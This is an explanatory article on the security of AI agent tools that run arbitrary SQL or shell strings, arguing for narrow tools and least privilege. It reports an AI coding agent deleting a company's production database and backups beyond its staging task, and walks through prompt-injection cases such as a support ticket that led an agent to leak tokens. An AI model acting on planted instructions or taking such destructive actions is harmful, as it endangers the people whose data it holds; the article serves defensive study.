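# Agent tools that run any command or query from one string: security risks and safer designs

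## How an AI agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a program that connects a large language model to other software so that the model can take actions as well as write text. By itself, a language model only takes in text and outputs text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how this leaves the user with a list of steps to carry out one by one, such as opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. With tools, the agent can carry out these steps instead. A tool is a function that a developer writes and makes available to the model, and the agent's software runs it when the model outputs a request for it.

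Some tools do one small thing, such as look up the weather for a city. Others pass a line of text to a command shell or a database, which runs whatever command or query it contains. These tools are convenient because one short definition covers a whole language of commands. They are also hard to secure, partly because of how agents call tools.

### A shop with a support agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers' messages. The shop keeps its data in 40 tables in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. One table holds the orders, and the others hold data such as addresses, payments, stock, staff accounts and supplier prices. Most customers want to know where their parcel is, so the agent needs order data.

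The developers could write a tool called `get_order`, which takes an order number, or a tool called `run_sql`, which takes a query in SQL, the language in which programs put questions and commands to a database. Here is how they might define `get_order`:

```json
{
  "name": "get_order",
  "description": "Return the status and shipping date of one order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
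    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "The order number"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The part under `inputSchema` follows JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. It defines one whole-number field and allows no others.

### One call from start to finish

A customer writes that order 58213 has not arrived. The agent's software sends this message to the model along with definitions of the available tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that these definitions go into the system message, which also contains the developer's instructions. They take up space there, and the developer pays for them like any other input. The model therefore receives `get_order` as a few lines of text containing a name, a description and a schema, without the code.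 Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that Claude, Anthropic's model, receives only the schema that the developer provided and the result that the developer's code returned.

From the customer's message and the description of the tool, the model works out that it needs the order's status. It then writes a tool call, which is a second small piece of structured text:

```json
{ "name": "get_order", "arguments": { "order_id": 58213 } }
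```

As Anthropic puts it, the model "never runs anything on its own"; it only emits a request. The agent's software reads the tool's name from the request and starts that tool's handler, which is ordinary program code with no AI in it. The handler of `get_order` takes the number 58213, looks up the matching row in the database, and returns what it finds.

To do so, it needs authority, meaning the credentials and permissions under which it acts. In the shop's case, this is a database login. (Google's ready-made Postgres tools also require the developer to set up a database user.) The database checks what this login may do. Unless the developers pass along more information, it cannot distinguish between requests that originate with a programmer, a model or a stranger's email, so it treats them all alike.

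The result then goes back to the model as text, such as `{"status": "shipped", "shipped_on": "2026-10-02"}`. OpenAI tells developers that the result should typically be a string, in any format they like, and that the model will interpret it as needed. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the result is a line about the weather in San Francisco. The program puts this line in a block marked as a tool result, places the block in a message with the user role, and sends it to the model along with the whole conversation so far. Failures usually go back to the model the same way. If the shop has no order 58213, the handler can return a sentence saying so, and the model can correct the number and try again.

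Once the row is in its input, the model either writes the reply to the customer or makes another call. Anthropic describes this process as a loop, which the agent's software repeats as long as the model's responses contain tool calls. One response may contain several calls. Web search and a few other tools run on the model provider's machines, but ordinary code still executes the model's calls there.

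The developer defines in advance what a handler can do and what shape its input has, and the model then chooses during the conversation which handler to run and with which values.

### Tools from an MCP server

In the simplest set-up, the handler is part of the agent's own code. Often, though, it is in a separate program, and the agent and that program communicate through a shared protocol. This is usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents over this protocol.

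The agent sends `tools/list`, and the server returns the definitions of its tools. Later the agent sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the handler and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires each definition to include a name and an input schema like the one above. Most other fields are optional.

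Writing such a server takes little effort. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, shows one built with FastMCP, a free Python library. The developer writes a normal function that adds two integers and puts one line above it to mark it as a tool. The library takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the comment inside the function, and its schema from the function's parameters. Beretta and colleagues also distinguish servers that run on the user's own machine, where they execute code directly, from servers that a third party hosts, where the main concern is access to data.

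In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The figure counts downloads, not users, and is no doubt inflated by automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same package, but it suggests that this arrangement is now common. The arrangement also means that the person who assembles an agent often did not write the handlers it runs, and may have no more information about them than the model is given.

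### Typed arguments and free-form strings

The order number in `get_order` is a typed argument. It must be an integer, and software can check this before the handler starts. A developer can restrict a type further, for example by allowing only the values "celsius" and "fahrenheit". OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's output follow the schema as it is generated. Without that mode, the match is only "best effort". MCP requires servers to validate all tool inputs.

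Now the other way of giving the agent its order data:

```json
{
  "name": "run_sql",
  "description": "Run an SQL query on the shop's database and return the rows.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The SQL query to run"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

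The definition looks much like the first, and it is true to life. The Model Context Protocol specification itself uses a tool called `execute_sql` as a sample, with a region and a query as its arguments, both of them strings. For the customer with the missing parcel, an ordinary call would be:

```json
{
  "name": "run_sql",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE order_id = 58213"
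  }
}
```

The database returns the same row as before, and the customer gets the same answer. If she then asks how many parcels the shop has sent her this year, the model can write a new query, but `get_order` cannot return that count.

The schema of `run_sql` does very little checking, however. It establishes that the query is a string, and every piece of text is a string. In outline, the two handlers look like this:

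```python
def get_order(order_id):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT status, shipped_on FROM orders WHERE order_id = $1",
        order_id)

def run_sql(query):
    return db.query(query)
```

The developer wrote the SQL in `get_order`, and the model supplies only a number for `$1`, whereas in `run_sql` the model writes the SQL itself.

An interpreter, the program that gives the string its meaning, then processes that text. For SQL, the interpreter is the database engine. The PostgreSQL manual, in the copy that begriffs hosts, describes the stages. The engine first parses the statement, breaking the text into words and working out their grammar. It analyses the result by matching the words to actual tables and columns, and rewrites it if the database has rules that require this. Then it plans how to fetch the data and executes the plan. The query is only text until the engine parses it,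 and that text alone determines which operation the engine performs on the shop's data.

A developer can split these stages by using a prepared statement. The engine parses and analyses a fixed text before it receives the values, so the values cannot change what the statement does. The handler of `get_order` relies on this, as do real tools like it. The example in Google's *postgres-sql* looks up flights by airline and flight number, using SQL fixed in the tool's configuration with two placeholders for the values.

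A command shell is also an interpreter, which reads a line of text and starts the programs it specifies. The tool in Docker's *Shell Tool* takes a string called `cmd`, with an optional working directory and time limit, and runs the command in the user's own environment. The time limit is typed as a whole number of seconds, while `cmd` can hold any command. Docker tells the model which shell it is writing for, because the same string can mean different things in different shells. For example, `&&` joins two commands in bash, the usual shell on Linux, but is a syntax error in Windows PowerShell 5.1. So nobody can be sure what a command does without knowing which interpreter will run it.

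A string becomes an instruction only if the tool's handler passes it to an interpreter. For example, a weather tool may accept a city name as a string, and if its handler only looks the name up in a list, the string stays data.

### Prompt injection and untrusted arguments

Before the model writes the arguments for a tool call, it has read the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the customer's message, and the results of earlier calls. These sources do not all deserve the same trust. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction.

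In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote text that the system would later read. A customer can attack the shop's agent in the same way by writing an instruction in her message, or in the delivery note on an order, which the model reads when a tool call returns that row.

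David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, the older flaw it is named after. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a web form and the database engine reads it as part of a command. Prepared statements prevent this because the engine keeps commands and values separate. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to favour their instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but he thinks it "very possible" that the flaw will never be fully fixed.

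An attacker who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence what it writes, including the arguments of a tool call. A schema does not prevent this. Strict mode guarantees that `order_id` is an integer, but an attacker may still have caused the model to choose that integer. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, therefore advises treating the model "as any other user" and validating whatever it passes to the functions behind it. The handler should check a tool call's arguments as carefully as a web application checks a submitted form, even when they match the schema.

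Checking a string of SQL or shell is much harder than checking an integer, because the string can contain any command that the interpreter understands and the login permits. The principle of least privilege, an old security rule, limits the damage when a check fails by giving a program only the permissions its task requires. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* adapts the rule to language models by proposing that the functions available to a model should change with the data it has just read. David C relays a shorter version from a discussion between two developers, in which a model that processes someone's text drops to that person's privileges. While the shop's agent reads a customer's message, it should be able to do only what that customer could do.

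## Tools whose string argument chooses the operation

The handler of `run_sql` is one line long. Depending on the text it receives and on what its login permits, that line can read an order, change a price or delete a table. A shell tool works the same way. Developers have no settled name for such tools. Call a tool an omnibus tool if it meets three conditions:

- It has one handler, which runs on every call.
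- It takes a free-form string written in a language with many operations.
- An interpreter reads that string and picks the operation from it.

An omnibus tool runs every operation through one handler under one name, while an agent with 40 narrow tools has a separate handler and name for each. An omnibus tool can also perform operations that nobody at the shop wrote code for. For example, `run_sql` can delete a table because PostgreSQL supports it.

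### Borderline cases

Here is how seven common kinds of tool fare against the three conditions:

| Tool | One handler | String in a language with many operations | Interpreter picks the operation | Omnibus tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tool | Yes | Yes | Yes, the shell | Yes |
| `run_sql` | Yes | Yes | Yes, the database engine | Yes |
| GraphQL endpoint | Yes | Yes, as many as the server's schema defines | Yes, the GraphQL server | Yes |
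| HTTP tool with method and path | Yes | Yes, if the service offers many | Yes, the service at the other end | Usually |
| URL fetcher | Yes | No, it only fetches, though from any address | Not normally | Borderline |
| Tool with a closed list of actions | Yes | No | No, the handler's own code does | No |
| Free-text search box | Yes | No | No | No |

GraphQL is a query language for web services. A client sends a query to a single address, and the server uses the query to determine which data to return or which change to make. The server's developers write a schema that limits what a query can do. If the shop's GraphQL server offered only order data, a tool that passed queries to it would be fairly harmless. It would still be an omnibus tool, because the definition depends on how a tool works and not on how much it can do.

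The HTTP tool takes a method, such as GET to read or DELETE to remove, and a path, such as `/orders/58213`. The service uses the method and path together to choose which of its routines to run. The developer can restrict the method to a short list, but the path is free-form. The input has almost no grammar, but it can select as many operations as the service has. If there are only two paths, the tool is hardly broader than two narrow tools. When the service's developers add a routine, the agent can call it without any change to the tool.

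A URL fetcher is harder to classify. Its handler always sends a GET request, which by web convention only reads data, so the string normally changes only where the tool reads from. But some sites break this convention and let a plain link cancel a subscription or confirm an order, so fetching a URL can also trigger those actions.

Suppose instead that the shop writes a tool called `order_action`, whose `action` argument accepts only "status", "cancel" or "refund". This argument also selects an operation, but the developers wrote all three operations and can list them, so the tool is not an omnibus tool. It is not a narrow tool either, because one name covers both looking up an order and refunding it.

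The search box accepts any text, including text that looks like a command. Some search engines give quotation marks or minus signs a special meaning. The tool still performs a search, whatever the customer types.

None of this is visible in the input schema, which can be identical for the search box and `run_sql`.

### OWASP on open-ended extensions

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers such tools. Excessive Agency is its name for the weakness that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, and the root causes it lists are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. To limit functionality, it advises avoiding "open-ended extensions" where possible ("extension" is OWASP's general word for a tool). Its two examples are running a shell command and fetching a URL, so "open-ended extension" is slightly broader than "omnibus tool".

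OWASP illustrates the advice with an application that needs to write output to a file. A tool that only writes files is safer than one that runs shell commands, because the shell tool would also let the model run any other shell command.

Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. In OWASP's press release (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, also gives the new rank and says that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk. The rank covers the whole category, including excessive permissions and missing approval steps, so it is only weak evidence about omnibus tools.

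Prompt injection remains in first place. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP now advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do and what its output can reach.

The 2025 entry also includes a case in which a developer builds a tool to run one specific shell command, but the tool fails to block other commands. This is a different problem from a general shell tool, because the developer made a mistake rather than choosing to let the agent run any command.

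### Injection flaws and parameterised queries

The mistake is an injection flaw: a tool that its developer built to do one thing, and that an attacker can make do another. Suppose the shop adds a tool for finding a customer's orders by email address, and a hurried developer writes the handler like this:

```python
def find_orders(email):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
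```

The code pastes the address between two quotation marks and sends the result to the database. If the address contains a quotation mark, the quoted value ends early, and the database engine parses the rest as SQL. An attacker can use this to see other customers' orders or, if the database login allows it, to read other tables.

The classic defence is a parameterised query, the kind that `get_order` uses, with a placeholder for the value:

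```python
def find_orders(email):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT order_id, status FROM orders WHERE email = $1", email)
```

An address full of quotation marks and SQL keywords is now just a strange address that matches no order.

Escaping the quotation marks in the input is a weaker fix. *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) gives the example of an online store that lists a customer's saved credit cards of a chosen type. The store's code escapes every quotation mark in the input, but the card type is a number, and numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks around them, so an attacker can add SQL without using one. If he enters a card type followed by OR and a condition that is always true, the page shows every card number in the database.

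### Su and Wassermann's definition

To say exactly what makes such input an attack, Su and Wassermann treat a web application as a function that takes input strings and produces a query *q* by joining pieces end to end:

*q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₗ

Each piece is either a constant string that the programmer wrote or an input that has passed through a filter. In the card example, the constants select card numbers from the accounts table and compare two columns, and the inputs are the user name and card type.

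The database engine turns the finished query into a parse tree, which shows its grammar. The whole statement is at the root, clauses and conditions branch off below it, and the individual words are the leaves. When a customer enters an ordinary name and the card type 2, each input has its own node in the tree, with only that input beneath it. The attacker's card type has no such node, because its first character belongs to the comparison the programmer wrote and the rest forms a new condition alongside it.

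Under this definition, the programmer chooses a set *U* of grammatical symbols that an input may stand for, such as a number or a piece of quoted text. An input is a "valid syntactic form" if the grammar can produce it from one of those symbols and it occupies a node of that kind in the query's parse tree. A query is an injection attack if it parses correctly and at least one of its inputs is not a valid syntactic form. The definition treats queries that do not parse as harmless because the database would reject them.

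Su and Wassermann built a checker on this rule. It marks the beginning and end of each input, tracks these marks into the finished query, and blocks the query if any marked passage doesn't match a permitted form. In tests on real web applications, using lists of known attacks and legitimate inputs, it made no errors and took about three milliseconds per query.

The set *U* can be broad. For example, Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users save search conditions. A programmer could reasonably allow whole conditions as input there, because even a condition that is always true does no harm and only produces a longer list of bugs.

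Su and Wassermann's definition of an attack assumes that the constant strings represent what the programmer intended. If a programmer mistakenly writes a query that deletes a needed table, that query is not an attack under this definition. They think this is reasonable for web applications because such an application is "not intended to be simply an interface for arbitrary interaction with the database".

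### A query without a template

`run_sql` is such an interface. Its handler adds no constant strings, so in the formula the query is just the input, and the root of the parse tree always covers that input exactly. If the developers let *U* include whole statements, every query that parses is a valid syntactic form, so a command to delete the orders table doesn't count as an attack. If they allow only numbers and quoted text, every query counts as an attack, even one that looks up a customer's parcel.

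They could choose something in between, such as allowing only statements that begin with SELECT, but they would then have to decide which queries are acceptable. With `get_order`, the developer had already made that decision by writing the one query the tool would run.

Parameterised queries have the same problem. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a statement, so a template containing only `$1` is not valid SQL. The developers could usefully change `run_sql` to take a query with placeholders and a separate list of values, so that the apostrophe in a customer's name, such as O'Brian, would no longer break the query. But the model would still write the template after reading messages from strangers, whereas Su and Wassermann's definition treats the template as trusted because a programmer wrote it before any attacker supplied input.

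### What a large scan counts as a flaw

Researchers have started to look for injection flaws in MCP servers on a large scale. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 open-source servers for three kinds:

- command injection, where an argument ends up as part of a shell command
- path traversal, where a file path leads out of the folder it should stay in
- server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes the server contact an address that he cannot reach himself

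Sun and colleagues' system first analyzes the server's code without running it. It follows each tool argument through the program and raises an alert if the value can reach a dangerous function, such as one that starts a shell, without passing a suitable check. A second pass matches each alert to a tool. To test whether the flaw can be exploited, a language model writes prompts in four styles and a real agent connected to the running server acts on them, while hooks inside the server record how far the attacker's value gets. The system repeatedly selects the most successful prompt and rewrites it. They counted a flaw only when a prompt produced a visible effect.

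They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which have so far received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. One is in bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. It shows that a narrow schema does not help much if the handler sends the value to a shell. Bytebot's tool `computer_write_file` is meant only to write files, as OWASP recommends, but its handler inserts the file path into a shell command that runs with full administrator rights. An attacker who controls the path can therefore run any command inside the agent's container.

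The usual fix is for the handler to pass the program's name and its arguments as separate items, without a shell parsing them. This is the shell equivalent of a parameterised query. Sun and colleagues consider it the strongest defence they saw in the servers' code, but the program may still treat a value as one of its options, a weakness known as argument injection.

Another flaw was in a tool called `git`, which has an `action` argument that selects the operation. The tool inserted a different argument, the file path, into a shell command. Exploiting this took eight rounds because the model kept cleaning up the odd-looking path before passing it on. Models can block some attacks by accident in this way, but here a reworded prompt was enough to stop the model from changing the path.

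Sun and colleagues do not count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because calling it is "expected behavior". This makes sense for their project, which was to find mistakes and report them to developers, since a shell tool that runs a shell command contains no mistake. But it means that a server counts as vulnerable if an attacker can trick its file-writing tool into running commands, and does not if it has a tool meant to run any command. The figure of 106 therefore does not measure how many of the 39,884 servers have an omnibus tool, and neither does any count of CVE numbers.

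The exclusion also affects how Sun and colleagues score other scanners. They tested two on 130 servers that human experts had checked and cleared of injection flaws. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 56 of these servers and Cisco's scanner flagged 32, while their own system flagged none. They treat all of these flags as false alarms, and explain that Cisco's scanner judges tools by their descriptions and so labels some "with legitimately powerful functionality" as unsafe. Some of those alarms would be useful to someone trying to avoid omnibus tools.

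It is also not always obvious what a tool's author intended. The list of flaws includes a request forgery in the server url-download-mcp, whose name suggests it is meant to download from any URL it receives, and a command injection in command-executor-mcp-server. The scan did not cover SQL injection, so it would have missed both the flaw in the careless version of `find_orders` and the breadth of `run_sql`.

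### A server meant only for AWS commands

One MCP server has a tool that is broad by design and has also had injection flaws. The server gives agents access to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, through the AWS command-line program. *AWS MCP Server*, its page on PyPI (the public index of Python packages), describes two tools that cover more than 200 AWS services. One looks up documentation, and the other runs AWS commands and can pass their output through a few text utilities. According to the page, the server "executes whatever AWS commands Claude requests" and the user's AWS access policy determines which of them succeed.

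This server is openly an omnibus tool for AWS commands. It is supposed to block commands unrelated to AWS, but it has failed to do so at least twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-5277* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a crafted prompt could run arbitrary commands on the machine hosting the server. The developer fixed this flaw in version 1.3.0.

In September 2025 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to software makers, reported another flaw. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) aws-mcp-server AWS CLI Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the flaw is in how the server handles its list of allowed commands and lets an attacker run code on the server without logging in. The developer rejected the report in December. The Zero Day Initiative published it in April 2026 and advised restricting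 interaction with the product. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-288* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10.

An attacker could use prompt injection to make an agent delete all of a company's files from AWS storage with an ordinary AWS command that the access policy permits. There would be no flaw in this server to report, because it would have worked as its page describes. Making the agent run a harmless program on the machine that hosts the server would do the company far less harm, but that is a critical vulnerability with a CVE number.

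## Why one such tool widens the attack surface

For a tool that runs any command or query, attack surface is a more useful measure of danger than a CVE count, because it includes features that work correctly.

### Manadhata and Wing's metric

*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) informally describes the attack surface as all the ways an attacker can get into a system and possibly do damage. An attacker can call the system's methods (its routines), connect to its channels, such as network sockets, or supply data items, such as files. He does not need direct contact with the system, because he can write to a file that it reads later. An instruction in a delivery note gets into the shop's agent this way.

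Each of these resources has a weight, which is the damage an attacker could do with it divided by the effort he needs to use it. A method that runs with administrator rights therefore weighs more than one that runs with an ordinary user's rights. With *d* for damage potential and *e* for effort, the weights add up to three totals:

attack surface = (Σ *d*/*e* over methods, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items)

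Manadhata and Wing use these totals only to compare systems that do similar work. They say a large attack surface means that an attacker can probably exploit whatever vulnerabilities exist with less effort and do more damage, but not that the program has many vulnerabilities. Their metric grew out of a rougher one by Michael Howard of Microsoft, who listed the Windows features that attackers often used and weighted them by his own judgement. When Howard, Pincus and Wing compared seven versions of Windows, Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface, which fitted how the versions had fared against worms such as Code Red.

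`run_sql` is less safe than three narrow tools, even though it is only one method, because Manadhata and Wing weight each method by the damage an attacker could do with it and the effort required. An attacker who controls the query can do anything the database login permits, and needs only to write a message that the model follows. Manadhata and Wing did not design their weights for language models, so it is simpler to count the operations each tool allows and the data it can reach.

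### The argument in three premises

The case against giving an agent an omnibus tool has three premises:

1. Text from strangers can influence the string that the model writes.
2. That string can select any operation that the interpreter accepts and the tool's authority permits.
3. The agent's task needs only a few of those operations.

Anyone who steers the model can therefore also use operations that the task does not need. These surplus operations might help an attacker and do nothing for the shop. If *R* is the set of reachable operations and *N* is the set that the task needs, the surplus is the set difference *R* \ *N*.

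By definition, an omnibus tool's interpreter runs any string the agent sends, unless a filter blocks some strings first. A support agent needs very little of SQL, whereas an agent that helps a database administrator may need most of it, so less of the language is unnecessary for its job. Experiments are needed to test whether strangers can influence the string.

### How often planted text steers a model

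Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested seven models on 100 synthetic scenarios in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In one scenario, the model books a tutoring session for a user, and the result of its last tool call contains text planted by an attacker. The text tries to make the model call an unrelated tool that logs vital signs, using a blood pressure and heart rate the attacker chose. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the tool the attacker intended, with every number exactly right and any text arguments very close to the attacker's. The experiment therefore measured whether an attacker can determine the arguments of a tool call, as the first premise claims.

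The attacker was a group of AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable model in the test, in the attacker's role, the models resisted as follows:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted for 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted for all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
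| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

These conditions favoured the attacker. The planted text asked for harmless actions, which look less suspicious than deleting a database. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and the attacking agents received a score after every attempt, which a customer writing to a shop would not get. Each of the less capable attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

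Human attackers have succeeded with harmful requests too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 4.82% of attempts succeeded in scenarios where the agent used specialised tools, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

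A success rate of 0.5% is still a risk, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 successfully at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. But they could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the measured rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 19 models, attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check.

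The rates depend heavily on the model, the attacker and the number of attempts, so they don't show how likely an attack is to succeed against a particular shop. But every model in the first two tests failed to resist at least one attack, which is enough to support the premise.

### What the shop's agent can reach

The shop's support agent only needs to look up an order, list the caller's orders, and open a return. The developers could give it `run_sql` or write a narrow tool for each job, such as `get_order`, `list_my_orders` and `open_return`.

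If `run_sql` uses a database login with full rights, it can run SQL's four main data commands on every table: SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. With 40 tables, that gives 40 × 4 = 160 combinations of table and command, while the narrow tools can perform three operations.

If one of the 40 tables records returns, the three jobs need only SELECT on orders and INSERT on returns, two of the 160 pairs. The other 158 include reading supplier prices, changing stock figures and deleting staff accounts.

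The figure of 160 is also too low. A login with full rights can create, alter and drop tables. It can also run administrative statements, such as one that creates a new login, and call PostgreSQL's built-in functions, some of which read files on the database server. Each pair also covers a huge number of possible queries, and one query can combine several tables.

The difference in rows is just as large. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers with four orders each. A single `run_sql` query can return all 200,000 orders. `list_my_orders` can return only the customer's own four, as long as its handler takes her identity from her website login and not from the model.

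The version of `get_order` shown earlier accepts any order number without checking whose order it is, so an attacker could make the model look up other customers' orders one at a time. The attacker would learn only the status and shipping date of each, so even a narrow operation can reach too many rows. If the developers add an ownership check to all three handlers, a customer who plants instructions in her own message gains very little, because the agent can do nothing for her that she could not have asked for openly.

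### The confused deputy

A customer doesn't have permission to read the shop's tables, but she can send messages to a program that has it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

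Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing data.

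Hardy considers which check could have prevented this. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to put output there. It also could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to files there. A check for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy thinks the code was correct when written and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both its user and its operators, and could not specify which one it was using to open a file.

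Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so he cannot pass one to the compiler.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning software, predicts that AI agents will create many confused deputies. The shop's agent would be one, because it acts on the customer's request with the developers' login, and the database checks only the login.

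`run_sql` is worse than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the two file names separately, one from its programmers and one from its user, so a later version could treat them differently. The handler of `get_order` can likewise combine an order number from the model with a customer's identity from the website. With `run_sql`, the model has already mixed everything it read into one query, and the handler cannot separate the parts that came from the customer. The developers would have to run the entire query with the customer's permissions, for instance through database roles or row-level security (rules about which rows a login may see).

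### A support ticket that steered an SQL tool

In 2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack of this kind on the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases (summarised in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions addressed to an AI agent. A developer then asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, to list the latest tickets. When the agent reads the attacker's ticket, it may copy integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, from a private table into a new message on that ticket, where the attacker can see them.

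The developer's request needed SELECT on the ticket data. The attack also needed SELECT on the tokens and INSERT on the ticket messages. The agent could do all of this because it used a database role that bypasses row-level security.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Most attacks of this type depend on a user having connected several MCP servers that each provide part of this combination, but Supabase's server provided all three parts by itself. Its documentation recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from copying the tokens into the ticket, but Willison considers the risk enormous even in that mode.

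In a reply on Hacker News, Supabase complained that the researchers, General Analysis, had not followed its disclosure process or answered its messages. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a fuller response published in September, says there had been no reports of customers losing data this way. It adds that the database still enforces row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case.

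Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow commands in the results, and had experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It conceded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". The company now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of a running business), but admits that many people who build software alone with AI have no other database to work on.

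### A deletion with no attacker

An agent can also use the surplus by mistake. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API* (2026), a Cursor agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, and used an access token with broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported.

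PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate without the company's software. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) notes that he emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's bad decision. Railway let a single call delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

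Railway soon recovered the data. It also changed its API so that such a call no longer deletes a volume immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The agent's exact steps are uncertain because much of the press coverage relies on Crane's account, but the breadth of its access is less uncertain. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so the agent could do anything its token allowed through one interface, including deleting production storage. An agent with tools only for restarting and testing the staging copy could have made the same error of judgement without touching the live database.

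### Authority or interface

One objection is that the attack surface comes from the tool's authority rather than its interface. Supabase's case supports this, since the agent could read the tokens only because it had a privileged role. If the login behind `run_sql` could read only the caller's four orders, an attacker would get very little, whatever query the model wrote.

The objection is right about what authority can do, but it overlooks the other limit. Let *I* be the operations that a tool's interface can express and *P* the operations that its authority permits. The reachable operations are those in both sets:

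*R* = *I* ∩ *P*

For `run_sql`, *I* is the whole of PostgreSQL's SQL, so *R* equals *P*. For the three narrow tools, *I* contains three operations, so *R* cannot contain more, even if the login has full rights. A developer can reduce *R* by restricting *I* or *P*. Restricting *P*, the login's authority, is more robust because the limit still holds when a handler has a flaw, such as the injection flaw in the careless version of `find_orders`.

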